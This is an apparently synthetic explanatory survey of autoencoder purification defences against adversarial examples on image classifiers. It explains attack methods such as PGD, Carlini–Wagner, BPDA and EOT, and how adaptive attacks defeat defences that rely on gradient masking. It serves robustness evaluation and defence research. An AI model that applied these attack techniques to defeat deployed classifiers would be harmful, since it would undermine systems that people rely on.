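# Autoencoder Reconstruction as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples, and How Its Robustness Is Tested

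## Adversarial examples, autoencoders and how a defence is attacked

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong while people still see the original class. The input is usually an image, and the classifier is usually a neural network that computes a score for every class and picks the highest. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences against it ever since. One family of defences puts an autoencoder in front of the classifier or beside it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct normal images from a compressed representation, and researchers hope that reconstruction will remove small malicious changes.

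An autoencoder defence can stop every attack that doesn't account for it and still fail against the first one that does. A reported success is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless we know what the attacker knew about the defence and how thoroughly they searched for adversarial examples.

### How small is a small change?

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true class and $f_k(x)$ for the classifier's score for class $k$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an image $x'$ with

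$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $x'$ must stay in that range to be a valid image.

Nearly all the work uses one of two distances. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

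CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, so an attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, which is hard to notice in a photograph. The usual L2 budget on the same images is 0.5. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 3,072 values, each can change by only about 2.3/255, but the attacker may also use it all to move a single value by half its range.

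The allowed change to an image, or budget, differs between datasets. Tests on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, commonly allow an L-infinity change of 0.3, since the images are almost purely black and white and stay readable. Tests then report a defence's clean accuracy, on unmodified images, and its robust accuracy, on images attacked within a stated budget. The budget is only a proxy for whether people still see the original class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance measures human perception perfectly, and they use the common ones largely because earlier work did.

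*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses linear models to explain why such small changes matter. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size, though no value moves by more than a thirtieth of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if the weights are similar in size, it shifts the sum by only about 1.7 times that size. In the paper's test, such a change with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

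The gap between chosen changes and random ones suggests that defences trained on random noise may work poorly against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ on each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise. The experiment shows that training on random noise does not necessarily protect a model against adversarial changes, though it tested classifiers, and an autoencoder might do better.

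### Three kinds of autoencoder

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, defines an autoencoder as a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image of $d$ numbers into a much shorter list of $k$ numbers, the latent vector. The decoder turns the latent vector back into an image. Call the round trip $R(x) = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))$. Training adjusts both networks to make the average reconstruction error small:

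$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - R(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Since $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the networks cannot preserve every detail of an image and have to keep what the training images have in common. If both networks are linear, the best solution is principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that loses the least of the data. Nonlinear networks can also capture curved structure, but training them is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

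A denoising autoencoder gets a harder exercise. Training adds noise $\xi$ of strength $\sigma$ to the image and asks for the clean one back:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(x + \sigma\xi)\rVert^2 .$$

Copying the input no longer works, so the network has to learn which parts of a noisy image belong there.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, deals with another weakness. In a plain autoencoder nothing organises the latent space, and a latent vector taken from the gap between two clusters may decode to nonsense. A VAE starts from a fixed prior $p(z)$ over latent vectors, usually a standard normal distribution. Its encoder outputs a whole distribution $q(z\mid x)$ for each image, in practice a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent coordinate. The decoder defines $p(x\mid z)$, the probability of an image given a latent vector. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

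$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)} \log p(x\mid z) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term measures reconstruction quality. It is the log-probability of the original image under the decoder, averaged over latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution. With the usual Gaussian decoder of variance $\tau^2$, the log-probability for each latent vector $z$ is $-\lVert x-\mathrm{Dec}(z)\rVert^2/2\tau^2$ plus a constant. This is the squared reconstruction error with a minus sign and a weight, and a smaller $\tau$ increases the weight.

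The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. It is zero when the two coincide. For a standard normal prior it works out to

$$\tfrac12\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right),$$

which grows when the encoder places an image far from the centre of latent space or is very sure about where it belongs. The two terms pull against each other: precise codes help reconstruction and cost divergence.

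*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows why the ELBO is called a "lower bound". The log-probability of the image under the whole model equals the ELBO plus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the ideal one, $p(z\mid x)$. Since a divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log-probability. A defender could use the ELBO to measure how natural an image is, but a low value can mean either that the image is improbable or that the encoder handles it badly.

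Sampling also makes a VAE's output random. During training, the software computes $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\xi_j$ with the noise $\xi_j$ drawn separately, so that gradients can flow back to the encoder. An attacker can use the same method to compute gradients through the sampling step.

### Why redrawing might help

All these defences rely on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional set, the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Most points in that space, each an arrangement of 3,072 numbers, look like static. An adversarial perturbation is thought to push an image off the manifold, and reconstructing the image should move it back.

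Theory supports this picture for denoising autoencoders. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, argues that when data lie near a low-dimensional manifold, noise almost always pushes points away from it at nearly a right angle, so a model that learns to remove noise learns to move points back towards the manifold. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) shows this for data along a curve in a plane. The arrows from each input $x$ to its reconstruction $R(x)$ point towards the nearest dense stretch of the curve and have almost no length on it. In the limit of very small noise, the arrow is proportional to the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction where the density increases fastest. The picture is still used well outside image classification, as in *Conditional Denoising Model as a Physical Surrogate Model* (2026), which treats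 a trained denoiser as a projection onto the set of physically valid states.

The theory has gaps that matter for a defence. *Fortified Networks* (2018) notes that the arrows may be wrong far from the manifold, where training seldom draws samples, and that training with larger noise helps but blurs the data. In the plane experiment, some places with low density also had low reconstruction error, and the arrows there pointed outwards, so a good reconstruction does not prove that an image is natural. The natural image nearest to an attacked image of a cat may also show a dog, in which case moving to it would not restore the correct class.

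A defender can use a reconstruction in three ways. The simplest is to classify it: feed $R(x)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. This is a form of purification, the general name for changing an input before classification so as to remove a perturbation. A defender can instead compare the reconstruction with the input and reject the image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on clean images. Or the defence can run a search at test time for a nearby input that the autoencoder reconstructs well, and classify that. With a VAE the search can maximise the ELBO:

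$$\hat{x} = x+\delta^{*}, \qquad \delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{ELBO}(x+\delta).$$

*Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (2023) describes purification with the ELBO and adds the condition of semantic consistency, which requires the class predicted from a latent vector to match the class a person would see in the decoded image. Without that condition, a search could find a latent vector that decodes to a good picture of a cat but that the classifier still labels "dog". *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) searches over latent vectors instead of pixels, adjusting them until the generated image matches the input in colour and structure. It assumes that adversarial images lie close to the manifold and that the match will therefore recover the clean image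 without the perturbation.

### The standard attacks

An attacker computes how a network's loss changes with each pixel, just as training computes how it changes with each weight. The loss $L(x,y)$ is typically cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The attacker tries to make the loss high.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and takes a single step:

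$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and uses only its sign, moving each pixel value up or down by the full perturbation budget. No other change within the budget increases the loss more on a linear model, but one large step can easily overshoot on a curved loss surface.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

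$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. In each round it computes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$, for example 2/255, and then projects the result by moving any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length. Restarting from new random points reduces the risk that the attack fails because of a poor starting point.

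Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients. They also trained classifiers on PGD examples, a method called adversarial training, against which other defences are still usually compared. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still called PGD the standard benchmark attack. The conjecture is less reliable when a network's gradients are poor, and Croce and Hein attribute many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

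The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. In its L2 form the attacker picks a wrong target class $t$ and minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where the $Z_i$ are the logits, the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. While some other class leads, the second part is positive and pushes the target's score up. Once the target leads by a margin of $\kappa$, this part stops changing and the optimiser can concentrate on shrinking the perturbation. The constant $c$ sets the balance, and a binary search finds the smallest value that still produces the wrong class. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, the attack writes the image as $x'=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$ and searches over $w$. A larger $\kappa$ gives a bigger perturbation that fools the network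 more decisively and is more likely to fool other networks as well.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with all settings fixed in advance, so that a defender cannot tune them badly. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because one attack can miss weaknesses that another finds. For example, FAB did not lower the 79.28% clean accuracy of a network from Xiao and colleagues, but the two PGD variants reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and the four together to 18.50%.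 The original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

That case was extreme, but AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points and kept 44.04% robust accuracy. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard had AutoAttack scores for more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack's inventors recommend it as a minimal test. It is not tailored to any particular defence, which is a serious limit when the defence contains an autoencoder that an attacker could target.

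### Robustness that comes from bad gradients

When PGD finds no adversarial example, there may be none within the budget, or the search may have got stuck because the gradients were uninformative. The second case is called gradient masking. The defence appears robust only because its gradients don't help the attacker, who can still find adversarial examples by searching another way. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

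High confidence alone can mask a network's gradients. If the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero, and the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any decisions. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Croce and Hein's cross-entropy version of PGD and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

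Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three kinds of masking. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence repeats a computation many times. An ordinary autoencoder is smooth, so the attacker can often differentiate through it and the classifier together. A VAE that samples its latent vector has stochastic gradients, and a defence that searches at test time may have vanishing gradients.

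Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence forwards and substitutes something simpler when computing the gradient. A purifier should leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so $R(x)\approx x$, and the simplest substitute is the identity:

$$\nabla_x L\big(R(x),y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_u L(u,y)\Big|_{u=R(x)} .$$

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker, and useless against some defences. Approximating the purifier by the identity assumes that it changes images little, so the approximation is poor for a purifier that alters them heavily. A defence that survives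 BPDA may still fall to an attacker who computes the full gradient.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,L\big(t(x),y\big) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla_x L\big(t(x),y\big).$$

Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step against randomised defences. For defences with long internal loops, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable, in which the attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$ and searches over $z$. The attacker chooses $h$ so that the purifier does not change any $h(z)$, which means the calculation no longer includes the loop.

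They also list symptoms that suggest a defence is masking gradients. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does, as Square Attack did on the network from Xiao and colleagues. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient search missed. Allowing much larger perturbations should make the attack succeed much more often, and with no limit it should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Showing none of these symptoms is reassuring but doesn't prove that a defence is free of masking, as the list may not cover every kind.

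### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker targets the classifier and ignores the defence. A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design but not its trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and the defence, but not the random numbers a randomised defence will draw. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls these attackers zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge, and tests ten detection methods against them.

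The grey-box attack in that paper works by transfer. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. So the attacker trains a copy of the defended system on similar images, runs a white-box attack on the copy, and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the real system.

Testing a defence properly takes more than white-box access. The attack must also be adaptive, meaning designed for the specific defence under test. Against a detector, an adaptive attack must change the class and avoid detection at the same time. If the detector uses reconstruction error, the natural approach is to add $\lambda\lVert x'-R(x')\rVert^2$ to the loss the attacker already minimises, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. In the 2017 tests, the obvious loss often made a defence look far stronger than it was. With well-chosen losses, five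 of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten, from Grosse and colleagues, had caught FGSM examples almost perfectly, but the adaptive attack beat it every time with perturbations only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

Papers use "black-box" to describe quite different attackers. Mądry and colleagues use it for transfer attacks made on another network. Croce and Hein use it for Square Attack, which sends thousands of queries to the defended model and reads its scores. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* uses it for the limited-knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows the design of the defence and builds a copy. A high robust accuracy "under black-box attack" may therefore have been measured against an attacker who never queried the autoencoder or against one who queried it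 5,000 times per image, and only the description of the experiment shows which.

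## A denoising autoencoder placed in front of a classifier

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) was the first paper to propose a denoising autoencoder as a defence. Gu and Rigazio found that the autoencoder undid nearly all the damage from adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. The main weakness, which they also reported, was that an attack on the autoencoder and classifier together could fool the pair with smaller changes than the classifier alone had required.

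### The 2014 experiment

Gu and Rigazio trained four small networks on MNIST and attacked them with a forerunner of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It looks for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert_2 + L(x+r,\,l),$$

where $l$ is the wrong class the attacker wants and $c$ sets how much a large perturbation costs. They chose one value of $c$ for each network so that the attack succeeded on about 99% of images or more, and then measured the average size of the perturbations, which they call distortion. A defence helps if it forces the attacker to make larger changes.

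Their formula defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the values they report look like its square root. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a root-mean-square change of 0.084 is an L2 distance of about 2.4. A mean square of 0.084 would be a distance of about 8, which would nearly erase the digit. The ranking of the networks is the same under either reading.

Without a defence, distortions of 0.084 to 0.098 were enough to make the four networks misclassify almost every image. Simple filters helped somewhat. For example, blurring the images cut one network's error on adversarial examples from 99.9% to 43.5%, but raised its error on clean images from 1.8% to 2.6%.

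The autoencoder did much better. It compressed the 784 pixels to 128 numbers, and Gu and Rigazio trained it to turn adversarial images back into the originals and to leave clean images unchanged. With the autoencoder in front, the networks misclassified only 2.2% to 2.7% of adversarial examples. An autoencoder trained on one network's adversarial examples also worked on another's, with an error of at most 9.2%. They then trained an ordinary denoising autoencoder on Gaussian noise of strength 0.1, without any adversarial examples, and the error was still only 4.9% to 11.5%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that random noise helped little when they trained a classifier with it, so the noise is more useful for training an autoencoder, at least against an oblivious attacker.

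Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one deeper network and ran the same attack on it. With the autoencoder trained on adversarial examples, distortion fell to between 0.038 and 0.051. For the convolutional network it fell from 0.095 to 0.038, so the attacker needed less than half the original change. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness for the ordinary denoising autoencoder but give no distortions for it. They suggest that the autoencoder had blind spots because it learned to reconstruct digits without any information about what the classifier would do with them.

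### How a purifier can make a classifier easier to fool

A two-dimensional example shows how a purifier can stop the old attack and still make the system weaker. Suppose an image has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every natural image has $x_2=0$. The classifier computes the score $s(x)=x_1+10x_2$ and picks one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. For the input $(1,0)$ the score is 1, and the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

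$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert\nabla s\rVert_2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+10^2}}\approx 0.0995 .$$

The attacker ends up at about $(0.99,-0.099)$, having moved almost entirely along the axis that natural images don't use.

With a purifier $R(x)=(x_1+a x_2,\ 0)$ in front, the classifier receives a point on the first axis whatever the value of $a$, and the score becomes $x_1+ax_2$. The smallest successful change is then $1/\sqrt{1+a^2}$.

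| Purifier | Score of the pair | Smallest successful change | Score on the old adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1+10x_2$ | 0.0995 | 0 |
| Exact projection, $a=0$ | $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Leaky projection, $a=5$ | $x_1+5x_2$ | 0.196 | 0.50 |
| Overcorrecting projection, $a=-20$ | $x_1-20x_2$ | 0.050 | 2.97 |

All three purifiers reproduce natural images perfectly and restore the right class for the old adversarial example. With exact projection, a new attack needs a change ten times as large as the original, but with the leaky version it needs one only twice as large. The overcorrecting version behaves like the 2014 autoencoder in that it repairs the old example with room to spare, but a new attack needs only half the original change.

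So the gain depends on the autoencoder's own sensitivity, which clean images and oblivious attacks don't measure. For a smooth autoencoder and classifier, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$\frac{|s(R(x))|}{\lVert J_R(x)^{\top}\,\nabla s(R(x))\rVert_2},$$

where the Jacobian $J_R$ records how much each output value changes with each input value. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove the corresponding formula exactly for a linear projection followed by a linear classifier.

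They also compared ordinary principal component analysis with a sparse version, each placed in front of a small nonlinear network on MNIST. Each sparse component uses only about 5% of the pixels. Clean accuracy was nearly identical. Under white-box FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with the ordinary projection and stayed above 95% with the sparse one. An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel at once, so the attacker can change a component's value less when it reads fewer pixels.

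Training can leave weights like the 10 on the unused axis in place. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies small networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace. Because the data contain nothing outside the subspace, the weights that point out of it keep their random starting values throughout training. The trained network therefore has large gradients in those directions, and under further assumptions a small L2 change is enough to flip its answer.

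A plain autoencoder can have the same problem. If $x_2$ is zero in every training image, the value of $a$ has no effect on the reconstruction error, so training does not adjust it. With Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ on both values, however, the expected denoising error is $\sigma^2(1+a^2)$, which is smallest at $a=0$. Going by this example, denoising should make the pair harder to attack, at least close to the natural images.

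### Reducing the sensitivity directly

Gu and Rigazio concluded that a robust system has to be trained as a whole. They borrowed a penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which adds the size of $\partial h/\partial x$ to the reconstruction loss, where $h$ is the latent vector. This discourages the encoder from reacting sharply to small changes in the image. Applied to a classifier with output $y$, the natural penalty would be the size of $\partial y/\partial x$, the same quantity that sets the distance in the example. Computing it during training was too expensive, so they penalised each layer separately:

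$$\sum_{i}\Big(L(t^{(i)},y^{(i)})+\sum_{j}\lambda_j\Big\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(i)}}{\partial h_{j-1}^{(i)}}\Big\rVert_2\Big).$$

Here $t^{(i)}$ is the correct label for image $i$, $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, and $\lambda_j$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the result a Deep Contractive Network, which has no separate autoencoder.

| Network | Distortion, no defence | Autoencoder in front | Contractive penalty |
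|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based network | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The penalty raised distortion by 8% to 27% and clean error by up to half a percentage point. The attack still fooled the networks on every image. Training the 200-unit network with Gaussian noise in all its layers was easier and achieved much of the same gain, with a distortion of 0.099 compared with the penalty's 0.102. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) adds that Gu and Rigazio showed robustness only against this early attack, and that many stronger ones have appeared since.

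*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) kept the separate denoiser but changed what it learned, and moved from digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A standard denoising autoencoder cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3% because its narrow middle layer lost fine detail. A version with extra connections around that layer kept accuracy at 75.3%. It also left less than half as much pixel error on attacked images, but the classifier's layers amplified the noise that remained. At an attack budget of 4/255, its accuracy was only 20.0%, compared with 51.4% for the standard autoencoder.

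Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser so that the classifier's internal responses to the denoised image matched its responses to the clean image, instead of matching the pixels. This defence won a competition in 2017. But the attacks in their white-box tests were computed without taking the denoiser into account, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, and the attack could produce any chosen wrong class. They didn't need BPDA or any other special technique, since the denoiser was differentiable.

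Some researchers still don't test against attackers who know about the autoencoder. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) evaluates a single-layer autoencoder against one kind of computer-generated texture noise, and lists such attackers among its limitations.

### Six autoencoders under white-box attack

In February 2020 Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, asked which kind of autoencoder holds up best when the attacker targets the whole system. They compared plain, denoising and contractive autoencoders, and a variational version of each. For the contractive VAE they minimised

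$$-\mathrm{ELBO}(x)+\alpha\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

which penalises sharp changes in the mean of the encoder's distribution. They left its variance unpenalised, expecting changes in the mean to do more harm to the reconstruction.

The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a set of Belgian traffic signs. Training added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.4. The denoising models learned to return the clean image, while the others learned to reproduce their input.

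Hlihor and colleagues ran a modified Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test images per dataset. After each step, the attack clipped the perturbation to an L-infinity budget of up to 0.3 on the two greyscale datasets and 0.03 on traffic signs. They measured accuracy within that budget, whereas Gu and Rigazio had measured the average distance to an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes both as common definitions of robustness.

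Denoising clearly helped the ordinary autoencoder on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the VAE on MNIST, and did no apparent harm elsewhere. More training noise also made the combined autoencoder and classifier more robust, most visibly on the two greyscale datasets. Both findings fit the two-dimensional example, in which training with noise makes the autoencoder ignore directions in which natural images don't vary. Hlihor and colleagues plot their accuracies as curves and give no table, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

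The contractive penalty was less successful. It helped the VAE slightly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but otherwise made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. This is a little surprising, as the penalty targets sensitivity directly. It is possibly because the penalty covers only the encoder, so the decoder and classifier can still magnify a small change in the latent vector.

Hlihor and colleagues also made the VAE more random at test time by scaling up the variance of its latent distribution. This improved accuracy under large perturbations, but too much variance reduced accuracy on clean images. The attacker computed gradients with sampling switched off, which they describe as the worst case because noisy gradients would weaken the attack. However, an attacker using EOT could look for a perturbation that still works under the noise. The attack also used a confidence margin of zero,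 so its objective did not reward pushing an image far past the decision boundary, and random noise can easily move an image near the boundary back across it. The benefit of latent noise may therefore be smaller than these results suggest.

The VAE's regularised latent space gave no obvious advantage either. The plain autoencoder spread its encodings of clean images about three times as widely as the VAE did, but attacks shifted the encodings by similar amounts in both models. The attacks therefore moved the VAE's encodings further relative to their spread, which matters because some attacks target the encoding itself. Hlihor and colleagues could not clearly connect this difference to accuracy.

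All these accuracies are upper bounds, and some could be loose because the attack ran for only 100 iterations. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017), adversarial training appeared to make one type of network more robust when the Carlini–Wagner attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations, but the benefit vanished by 1,000, the number Carlini and Wagner recommend.

Hlihor and colleagues also fixed the attack's constant at 1 instead of searching for the best value, a shortcut that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes as a way to save time. The two-dimensional example shows the risk. With exact projection, and with the score standing in for the gap between two logits, an attacker who moves a distance $\delta$ towards the boundary minimises

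$$\delta^2 + c\,\max(1-\delta,\,0).$$

For $c=1$ the minimum is at $\delta=0.5$, so the attack stops halfway to the boundary and fails. For $c=2$ it reaches the boundary. Against the undefended classifier or the leaky projection, $c=1$ is enough. A fixed $c$ can therefore make the least sensitive system look unbreakable, though how much this affected the real networks depends on how steep their scores were.

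Hlihor and colleagues acknowledge other limits: their datasets are easy compared with CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and they tried no other strong attack. The comparison helps rank designs under one attack, but it doesn't establish that any of them is secure.

### Are autoencoders inherently robust?

In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that autoencoders have an inherent robustness that doesn't come from gradient masking. They placed a simple convolutional autoencoder in front of standard classifiers and computed every white-box attack through both networks.

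| Dataset | Attack and budget | Accuracy, classifier alone | Accuracy with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, 80/255 | 2.16% | 50.24% |
| MNIST | PGD, 20/255 | 30.63% | 71.24% |
| MNIST | PGD, 80/255 | 0.00% | 2.45% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 8.50% | 9.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 5/255 | 2.58% | 5.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10/255 | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 9.70% | 10.80% |

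Accuracy rises in every row, but the large gains are against the one-step attack and at a small budget on MNIST. At a budget of 80/255 (about 0.31), which is close to the usual one for MNIST, PGD fools the combined model on more than 97% of images. On CIFAR-10, the combined model keeps about 5% accuracy at a budget below the usual 8/255. The autoencoder may make the classifier slightly less fragile, but it provides little protection.

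To rule out gradient masking, Kim and colleagues made adversarial examples on substitute networks and transferred them to the original ones. With substitutes of the same structure and a perturbation limit of 80/255, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 1.11% for the classifier alone and 71.90% for the autoencoder and classifier together. They take this as evidence of real robustness, since defences that mask gradients often do badly against transferred attacks. But the white-box attack found adversarial examples for nearly all the images at the same limit, so the transfer result shows only that examples made on one autoencoder-classifier pair often fail on another. Kim and colleagues also concede that smaller gradients may explain part of the white-box gain on MNIST.

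Kim and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder adds robustness because it learns without class labels and so relies on features that an attack on the class doesn't disturb. Gu and Rigazio, by contrast, blamed the same lack of class information for the blind spots. To test their idea, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on an encoder's features while also training those features to support reconstruction. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD at 20/255 rose from 28.78% to 39.86%, but at 50/255 it rose only from 0.02% to 0.51%. Reconstruction seems to favour somewhat steadier features, but the larger perturbation budget removes nearly all the benefit.

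Even these white-box results may overstate the autoencoder's robustness. In *GRILL*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that a gradient has to pass back through every layer, and a layer that nearly flattens a direction also nearly erases the gradient along it. A smooth autoencoder can therefore mask gradients unintentionally, and an attack can miss a direction even if a later layer is very sensitive to it. To counter this, their attack rewards changes in the intermediate layers as well as in the final output, and it distorted the reconstructions of several kinds of autoencoder more than standard attacks did. They tested autoencoders without a classifier behind them, so the size of the effect on a defended classifier is unknown.

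Adding an autoencoder can also reduce the robustness a classifier already has. When Kim and colleagues put theirs in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under attack fell. Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, call this the robustness degradation effect. They trace it partly to training the pre-processor on a fixed set of adversarial examples generated without it, as Gu and Rigazio had done. To reduce the effect, they generate the training examples against the pre-processor and the classifier together. Changing the examples alone was not enough, so they also included the risk to the combined system in the training objective.

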